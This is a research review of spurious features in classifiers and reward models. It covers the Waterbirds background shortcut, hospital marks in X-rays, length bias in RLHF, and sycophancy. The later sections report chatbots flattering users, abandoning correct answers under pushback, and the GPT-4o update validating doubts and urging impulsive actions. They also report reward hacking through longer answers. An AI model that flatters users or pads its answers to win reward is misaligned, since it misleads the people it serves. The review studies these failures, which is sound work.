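The earlier layers of an image classifier turn the picture into a list of numbers, called its representation. The last layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up to get a score for each label. To find out whether the earlier layers or the last layer was at fault, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested it on the usual images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

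| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could distinguish the birds when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird and the background, much as the two terms add up in the worked example.

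If the representation already contains the bird, new weights in the last layer might be enough. Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Take a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group.
4. Train a new last layer on that set, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. Do this ten times with different balanced selections and average the weights.

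The next table compares worst-group accuracy after each kind of training. CivilComments is a set of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Ordinary | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
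| CivilComments | mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The new layer did about as well as group DRO overall, but it needs group labels only for the held-out images, while group DRO needs them for the whole training set. The baseline result of 74.9% is well above the 60.0% that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues first reported for the same kind of network, so part of any gain on this benchmark depends on how carefully researchers tuned the baseline.

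### Does the network know what a waterbird is?

The bird results suggest that it does, but ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned to recognise birds there rather than from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images like Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle pairs. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could classify the other half of the image almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched, the new layer did well if the other half was easier to classify, such as a second digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck.

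Shah and colleagues' finding therefore still holds in its most extreme case. They also proved that in a small network trained on artificial data, the weights on the complex feature barely move from their random starting values. Whether a model that relies on a shortcut has also learned the core feature depends on the data. A network seems to learn something about the core feature if the data include a few counterexamples to the shortcut, or if the core feature isn't much harder to learn than the shortcut.

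A better score after retraining also may not mean that the classifier relies less on the background. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, found that the method can work without group labels, and that in some cases balancing the classes is enough to produce a significant gain. This is plausible for a dataset like Waterbirds, where 77% of the training images are landbirds. A new layer that predicts "waterbird" more often will correctly classify more waterbirds on land, even if it uses no more information about the bird itself. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that the method can improve worst-group accuracy even when the held-out images have the same imbalance as the training set. The researchers' experiments did not support their first explanation for this improvement.

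Some faults also arise before the last layer. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, ImageNet classifiers tend to classify it by its texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on images with altered textures, which raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Some repairs to reward models likewise make only a linear change to a trained model, so they can work only if the model already represents what people value in a form that a linear change can use.

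### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

Spurious features also occur in real medical images, because hospitals leave marks in them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well pneumonia classifiers work at hospitals they were not trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues cite this study as an especially alarming example, because the networks relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals.

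A token contains no information about the lungs, but it can identify the hospital, and hospitals treat different patients. Suppose one hospital finds pneumonia in 30% of its X-rays and another in 1%, and a developer pools equal numbers from both. A classifier that recognises only the hospital, and scores every image from the first above every image from the second, has an AUC of 0.78, counting ties as half. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, so testing on images from either hospital alone, or from a new one, would reveal the problem.

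COVID-19 datasets had a more extreme version of this problem. If a developer takes all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another, any consistent difference between the collections predicts the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) write that developers had gathered their training data in a way that was nearly ideal for learning shortcuts. They traced the networks' outputs back to parts of the image and found that recent systems relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The systems appeared accurate but failed when tested at new hospitals. Group DRO could not have fixed such data, because the training set would have no positive images from the negative collection to give more weight to.

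DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital is not enough. Some shortcuts work at many hospitals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists the patient's position and text printed on the image among the features that models have used by mistake. If many hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a model that recognises the position will do well at all of them but miss the disease in a patient who can stand. The correlation is stable but irrelevant to what a doctor wants to know, so a model can pass an external test for the wrong reason. Failing one is still good evidence that something is wrong.

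Checking the data for shortcuts before training can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers, called detectives, that each test for one suspected shortcut, much as a hypothesis-only baseline tests for cues in the hypothesis. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an openly available dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

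### Vision-language models

Newer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from much more varied data than Waterbirds and are not trained to predict a single label. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) argues that the usual evaluations of these models do not check whether spurious features cause their mistakes. It introduces a benchmark for this purpose, made from correlations that arise outside contrived tasks such as Waterbirds, and examines whether a model can learn a general ability to ignore spurious features, including ones it has not seen.

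*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) still treated spurious correlations as an open problem. These models sometimes report objects that are not in the picture, and the paper names the frequent pairing of objects with particular scenes in the training data as an important cause. It says a model may keep relying on the background when the object is missing or hard to see. The paper makes this claim to motivate a new method, so it is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate. Invented objects could also come from associations learned from text. A model might report a fork in a kitchen photograph because text about kitchens mentions forks. Separating the two causes would take the same kind of test as Waterbirds, with objects removed from their usual scenes and placed in unusual ones.

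## Length in reward models

Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, and chatbots trained on those scores write longer answers. Length is the best-studied spurious feature in preference learning, partly because researchers can measure it by counting tokens. Length is less clearly spurious than the background of a bird photograph, since an answer may be long because it contains more of what the user wanted.

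### How much of the improvement was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers, using three datasets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. Stack pairs answers from the StackExchange technical forums and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the labels come from the instructions without anyone judging the responses.

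For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then a chatbot, both from Llama models with seven billion parameters. To separate the effect of length from other effects, they grouped the chatbot's answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared each group's average score before and after RLHF. A higher score within a group must come mostly from something other than length. The rest of the overall gain comes from answers getting longer.

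| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer before RLHF | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average answer after RLHF | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Pairs in which the longer response was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

On WebGPT, only about 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than longer answers. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the chatbot gave one sentence about muscle memory before RLHF and seven sentences afterwards, including the suggestion that some people choose to stay in one position. The 2% figure is rough because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%.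 Stack's share may be higher because its answers were already close to a length limit before RLHF.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The score is highest when an answer has the target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. A panel of simulated judges made from OpenAI models compared the resulting answers with the original chatbot's. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

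| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| RLHF with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers from the original chatbot | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The learned reward models did no better than the formula in two of the three cases, and only slightly better in the third. The judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the chatbot trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetition, so the chatbot had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, its win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Rewarding length can therefore improve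 answers under the right constraint, although the reward doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

### From a slight tilt to a strong one

The longer response was preferred in only 56% to 63% of pairs, yet length dominated the outcome. Some of this amplification happens during reward model training. Singhal and colleagues tracked how much higher the model scored the preferred response than the other in each training pair. The difference stayed near zero for most pairs, which suggests that the model did not learn a feature that explained the label. Where the difference was large, the model usually scored the longer response higher, including in most of the pairs where it scored the rejected response much higher.

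Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Raters had preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The model agreed with the raters on 86.8% of those pairs, but on only 39.3% of the pairs in which they preferred the shorter response. It therefore scored the longer response higher in about 78% of all pairs, compared with 66% for the raters.

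Optimisation turns a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. Suppose a reward model had learned only WebGPT's slight preference for longer responses, so that it scored the longer of two responses higher by ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points. A judge with that preference would choose the longer response 56% of the time, but best-of-N selection would pick the longest one every time. Under the RLHF formula given earlier, a 0.23-point difference multiplies the odds of the longer response by $e^{0.23/\beta}$. Singhal and colleagues used a β of 0.04, which makes the factor about 300. Their training stopped well before reaching that optimum, but every step pushed in that direction. DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

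The obvious remedy is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer response won as often as it lost. The results varied:

- On Stack, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The chatbot's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and the simulated judges preferred them to those from standard RLHF 57% of the time.
- On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.
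- On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so the overall tilt in the labels can't have been its only cause.

Length bias also depends on what the labels are meant to measure. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model to score harmlessness instead of helpfulness, the correlation between length and reward was about −0.3, probably because refusals are short and harmless.

### A separate score for length

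Chen and colleagues tried to remove length from the reward model without discarding data. Their method, ODIN, gives the model two output scores, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length, both computed from the same internal representation. During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict the rater's choice, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. An extra term in the loss pushes length out of one score and into the other:

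$$|\rho(r_Q, \text{len})| - \rho(r_L, \text{len})$$

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. The term is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the weights that produce the two scores at right angles. After training, the developer discards $r_L$ and trains the chatbot on $r_Q$. This is a form of the product-of-experts training described for HANS, with the length score as the bias model, except that the length score is trained alongside the quality score.

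With ODIN, the correlation between score and length on OpenAssistant fell to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight college students compared answers of similar length and preferred those from chatbots trained with ODIN to those from chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty.

Two other groups later tested ODIN against their own methods: Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, and Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. The table compares ordinary reward models with ODIN in all three studies. Anthropic's data consist of conversations with an assistant.

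| Data and study | Reward model | Accuracy, longer response preferred | Accuracy, shorter response preferred | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (Chen and colleagues) | ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 70.1% |
| | ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 69.2% |
| Anthropic (Zhao and colleagues) | ordinary | 80.1% | 58.7% | 70.8% |
| | ODIN | 78.7% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| WebGPT (Bu and colleagues) | ordinary | 80.6% | 35.8% | 62.2% |
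| | ODIN | 54.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% |

ODIN made little difference on the first two datasets. On OpenAssistant, it still scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, more often than raters preferred the longer response, even though the overall correlation between score and length was close to zero. This may be because the correlation covers answers to many prompts, while a preference pair compares two answers to the same prompt. On WebGPT, ODIN removed the bias toward longer responses, but accuracy fell by more than four points. Rival researchers ran this comparison and may have tuned ODIN less carefully than its inventors did.

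### When a longer answer is worth more

Some loss of accuracy is expected, as in the worked example at the start of the report, because the test labels are skewed in the same way as the training labels. Bu and colleagues suggest another reason for the loss: some prompts call for a long answer. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy may want one sentence. A repair that ignores length on every prompt would then discard a core feature on the first kind.

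In their experiment, removing length dependence reduced accuracy most on pairs they call "length-sensitive", where ODIN scored 54.9% and the ordinary model 80.6%. But they put a pair in this group whenever raters had preferred the longer response, without checking whether the prompt called for one. A model that stops favouring long answers will almost inevitably do worse on such pairs, whether the raters wanted the extra detail or were merely impressed by it.

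Their own method adds a third component to ODIN's two scores, using the prompt to set how much the length score counts. Its accuracy on WebGPT was 63.2%, a point above the ordinary model's, with almost no correlation between length and score. This is better evidence that length matters more for some prompts than others, since the component must predict from the prompt alone when length will help. The correlation between length and human ratings also differed between online forums on academia, cooking, baking and law, and their model's reliance on length followed those differences more closely than ODIN's did. However, with Llama-3-8B, the adaptive model was less accurate than the ordinary one (63.3% against 64.5%). Ratings alone also cannot show whether a forum's users upvote long answers because they need detail or because they reward effort.

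### Subtracting the length trend

A developer can also correct the scores of a finished reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. The method estimates the bias from the scores of many other responses of similar length and subtracts it. The preferred version fits a straight line around each length, giving more weight to responses of nearly the same length and less to outliers, so the overall trend can curve. It needs to curve if Zhao and colleagues are right that scores rise steadily with length for short responses and more slowly for longer ones.

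The numbers below are invented and show scores for four answers to one question. Each answer's trend value is the fitted average score for responses of the same length.

| Answer | Length | Score | Trend | Score minus trend | Score minus half the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 words | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| B | 100 words | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 200 words | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
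| D | 400 words | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

Before the correction, D leads A by 2.0 points, which gives an 88% chance that a judge would prefer it. After the correction, D trails A by 0.4 points and the chance falls to 40%, so best-of-N selection would keep A instead. By the corrected scores, A is very good for a short answer and D is ordinary for a long one. A fixed penalty of 0.01 points per word would have taken four points off D and put it last, because it keeps growing after the trend has flattened.

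The method assumes that, on average, quality is unrelated to length. If the 400-word answers in the sample were better, part of the 3.4 points reflected their quality, and the subtraction removes that part too. Huang and colleagues therefore let the developer choose how much of the trend to subtract. In the example, subtracting half of it puts D back in first place. To choose the right fraction, the developer needs to know how much of the trend reflects quality, and can't learn this from the scores.

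Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one is known to be better. Calibration raised the average score by 2.9 points, or 3.1 when they also applied a length penalty, and the worst result was a loss of about one point. The benchmark favours this method, since always choosing the shorter response gets 60% of the pairs right. Subtracting 1.4 times the length trend worked better than subtracting it once, as one would expect on a benchmark that favours short answers.

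Training chatbots with the corrected scores gave stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues used a reward model to label the training pairs for DPO, then measured the chatbot's win rate, adjusted for length. For Llama-3-8B, correcting the scores raised the win rate from 41.8% to 51.4% and shortened the average answer from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. A simple penalty of 0.001 points per character reached 50.0%, so most of the gain did not require the fitted trend. The penalty is less dependable, though, because its effect depends on the scale of a model's scores. In a separate test of eight reward models as judges, it made no difference for one.

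### Rewriting answers to separate content from length

Subtraction cannot distinguish a thorough long answer from a padded one. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) addressed this with counterfactual pairs, much as Kaushik and colleagues had done for film reviews. GPT-4o-mini rewrote responses to change either the length while keeping the meaning, or the content while keeping the length.

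Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a shorter answer B, and a program then rewrites A to B's length without changing its content. If the model now scores B higher, A's original lead probably came from its length. Kim and colleagues call a pair length-biased if more than half of such rewrites reverse the ranking. They found that 47% of 49,861 pairs were length-biased. They had selected only pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, so the rate for preference data in general would probably be lower.

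For each biased pair, they trained the reward model to score B above the shortened A, and to score A above a version of the same length with worse content, such as missing details or changed facts. A model ranked B above the shortened A and no person judged the pair, so any other bias in that ranking goes into the new data. Neither kind of pair stops a reward model from relying on another cue, such as a confident tone.

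An existing reward model with three billion parameters agreed with 24.9% of human votes in which the preferred response was much shorter than the other. Retraining raised this to 49.3%, which removed the strong preference for length but is no better than guessing. Its average on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, also close to guessing, so these tests do not show that the model had learned to judge content.

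The chatbots trained on these models improved more clearly. With the retrained reward model, the length-adjusted win rate against a fixed opponent was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for the original, and the answers were a little over half as long. The ordinary win rate also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%. A judge that favours long answers would have lowered that rate for shorter ones, so the content of the answers had probably improved.

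### How leaderboards adjust for length

Developers often measure progress with AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which GPT-4 compares each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, a developer could raise a chatbot's ranking by making it wordier. To prevent this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced an adjusted win rate in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts GPT-4's choice from the chatbot, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. The adjusted win rate is the regression's estimate for answers of equal length. For example, a chatbot that wins 60% of comparisons has log-odds of 0.41. If the regression attributes 0.5 to length, subtracting that leaves −0.09, which is an adjusted win rate of 48%.

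The adjustment made the leaderboard harder to manipulate by telling a chatbot to be brief or wordy. Huang and colleagues report that a measure of how much such instructions change a chatbot's win rate fell from 27.9% to 11.0%. According to *RainbowPO*, the adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, from 0.93 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues found a similar gain with the same Arena data, but with a later ranking that included more chatbots, the correlation rose only from 0.944 to 0.953. The adjusted and unadjusted AlpacaEval rankings correlate at 0.958, so the adjustment left the overall order mostly intact, although individual chatbots may have moved several places.

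Chatbot Arena's developers applied the same kind of regression to human votes, adjusting for headers, lists and bold text as well as length. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, adjusting the Arena ranking for length raised its correlation with the adjusted AlpacaEval ranking from 0.953 to 0.969 and lowered its correlation with the unadjusted AlpacaEval ranking from 0.944 to 0.917. This suggests that human voters shared some of GPT-4's preference for length. The regression cannot show whether that preference was mistaken, because it removes the effect of useful detail along with that of padding.

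## Sycophancy in preference data and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. A reward model can learn it from raters who choose a pleasing answer over a correct one. Much of the bias toward length came from training that exaggerated a slight preference for longer answers, but when raters choose wrong answers, even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward those answers.

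In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants commented more favourably on a poem, an argument or a maths solution if the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 conceded a mistake on 42% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 98%, often after a correct answer. Developers had trained all five with human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the preference data.

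### What the raters rewarded

They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly feature i affects the predicted choice. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of the features as the score. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, compared with about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters, so the features are a reasonable summary of what predicts the raters' choices.

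Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response was preferred, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. The effects were small. A single feature raised the chance of being preferred from 50% to at most about 56%, a weight of 0.24, which is about the size of the preference for longer answers in WebGPT.

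The feature's weight in the regression could come partly from raters who rewarded ordinary helpfulness rather than sycophancy. GPT-4 labeled which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A response could fit that description by giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe, which a good assistant should do, or by repeating the user's mistake about nutrition.

Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 266 misconceptions, in which agreeing with the user was meant to be wrong every time. A language model wrote persuasive paragraphs in favour of each misconception, and the researchers kept the best of 4,096 attempts. They compared these paragraphs with two kinds of truthful answer, using the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2:

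- Against a one-line correction such as "I don't think that's right", the reward model preferred the sycophantic answer 95% of the time.
- Against a correction that explained the mistake, it usually preferred the truthful answer. On the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic one 45% of the time.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than the 45%, because it comes from comparing a full paragraph with a single sentence that gave no reasons. A reward model that favoured long or detailed answers would also choose the paragraph, even if it had no preference for agreement. The 45% comes from a fairer comparison, but some of the hardest "misconceptions" are debatable, such as the claim that the Weight Watchers program is "sensible and long-standing". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the statements may be true.

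They also collected five human judgements on each pair of sycophantic and explained answers. People tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves and were not allowed to look anything up, so the experiment measured whether people can recognise a persuasive falsehood and gives little evidence about whether they enjoy hearing that they are right. Either weakness would lead raters to prefer some false answers, but using better-informed raters would only fix the failure to recognise falsehoods.

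### What optimisation did to sycophancy

If a reward model gives agreement higher scores, optimising a chatbot for those scores should make it more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues found that this happened only sometimes. They drew up to 32 answers per prompt from an earlier Claude model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. With more answers to choose from, the chosen answer was less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and repeated mistakes increased. In another model trained with a different reward model, biased feedback and wrong answers increased, while repeated mistakes showed no clear trend.

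One likely reason for the mixed results is that the raters also rewarded truthfulness. When the user is wrong about a fact, a response can't both agree and be correct, so the outcome depends on which is rewarded more. Praise for a mediocre poem contradicts no fact, so the reward for truthfulness does less to discourage it. This would fit the rise in biased feedback in both training runs, though it does not explain why Claude 2 repeated more of its users' mistakes.

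The reward model selected sycophantic answers more often than better judges did. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation, the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers. In another test, they drew 4,096 answers from a model told to argue for the misconceptions. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model's top-scoring answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge, which picked a truthful answer whenever there was one, would have picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. So in roughly half of these cases, a truthful answer was available and the reward model scored a false one higher.

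Sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed to it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. The stages were pretraining on general text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training with DPO or a related method. Two families also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses on three tests.

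| Test | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
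| Flatters the user in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that it plays a secondary role. They emphasise that the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models. This understates some changes, because a model that ignored the user would still score about 50% on the opinion test. Measured from that baseline, preference training increased Tülu 3's sycophancy by about a fifth.

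The first test uses SycEval, a benchmark that varies the timing and strength of the user's objections together and so cannot separate their effects, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). This flaw matters less when comparing stages of the same model.

These results are good evidence that preference training does not cause all sycophancy. Human preferences may still be partly responsible, because fine-tuning data can include answers from existing chatbots, which could pass on sycophancy that those chatbots learned from raters. The results also do not show what happens when a developer rewards a chatbot directly for its users' approval.

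### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI did this in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The company's detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
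| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the detailed account |

OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

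An example with invented numbers shows how a change in weights could have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and two points higher on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher. If β = 0.1, the RLHF formula multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by about 0.02 in the first case and 7.4 in the second, so training switches from suppressing the flattering answer to encouraging it, even though neither signal has changed.

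OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. The account does not give the weights of the reward signals, identify the primary one or report a training run without the thumbs data. The explanation is plausible given what Sharma and colleagues found in preference data, but outside researchers could not check what caused the flattery.

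Before release, the update's results on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It has not published the test results, so outsiders cannot judge how strong those signals were.

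The A/B tests, like a randomly chosen test set, could share the biases of the training data. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between answers and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model partly on such ratings. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and testing. The expert testers were the only check that OpenAI describes as picking up the problem, and their judgement did not depend on those ratings.

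OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a user who never discovers a mistake may stay satisfied with the answer.

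### Sycophancy in newer models

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured sycophancy in GPT-5.4-mini under four conditions. In the baseline, the model had no special instructions. In the other three, they told it to put accuracy before agreement ("objective"), to be gently supportive ("soft"), or to agree even when the user was wrong ("hard").

| Condition | Accepts the user's assumptions | Gives warmer feedback if the user likes the work | Accuracy after repeated objections |
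|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20.3% | 65.2% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 50.5% | 94.7% | 59.6% |
| Soft | 58.8% | 91.6% | 44.7% |
| Hard | 71.6% | 90.4% | 8.7% |

The last column covers TruthfulQA questions on which a simulated user kept arguing for another answer. Without such pressure, all four versions scored 53% to 54% on a test of general knowledge, so the instructions changed how the model responded to people without affecting its general knowledge. The baseline model was at least as biased in its feedback as the versions told to be agreeable, but it kept its correct answers much more often than the hard version, a difference that a single sycophancy score would hide.

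Sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose in one generation and fell in the next. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, collected 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models to prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, and had a Gemini model rate their sycophancy from 1 to 5. Without special instructions, the average was 1.90 for Gemini 2.0, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. Responses to prompts that demanded praise averaged 3.27, and a short instruction to put truth before agreement reduced this to 1.28.

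An AI judge's scores may also depend on the length of an answer, as GPT-4's do on AlpacaEval. If one model writes longer answers than another, part of any difference in their sycophancy scores may be due to length rather than agreement.

Keough's ratings have clearer weaknesses. The main judge was one of the eight models, and the five people who checked a sample of its ratings included Keough and three family members. Four AI judges agreed closely on clean responses but differed by an average of 1.66 points on moderately sycophantic ones. A gap of a few tenths between two models is therefore hard to interpret, though the drop from 3.27 to 1.28 is probably too large to come from the judge alone.

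Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time.

### Is agreement spurious if users want it?

Calling agreement a spurious feature assumes that users want something else. Agreement could be irrelevant or harmful when a user asks for facts but could be what the user wants when asking for encouragement, so Bell and Wang's grounds for objecting to a correlation do not settle whether agreement is spurious.

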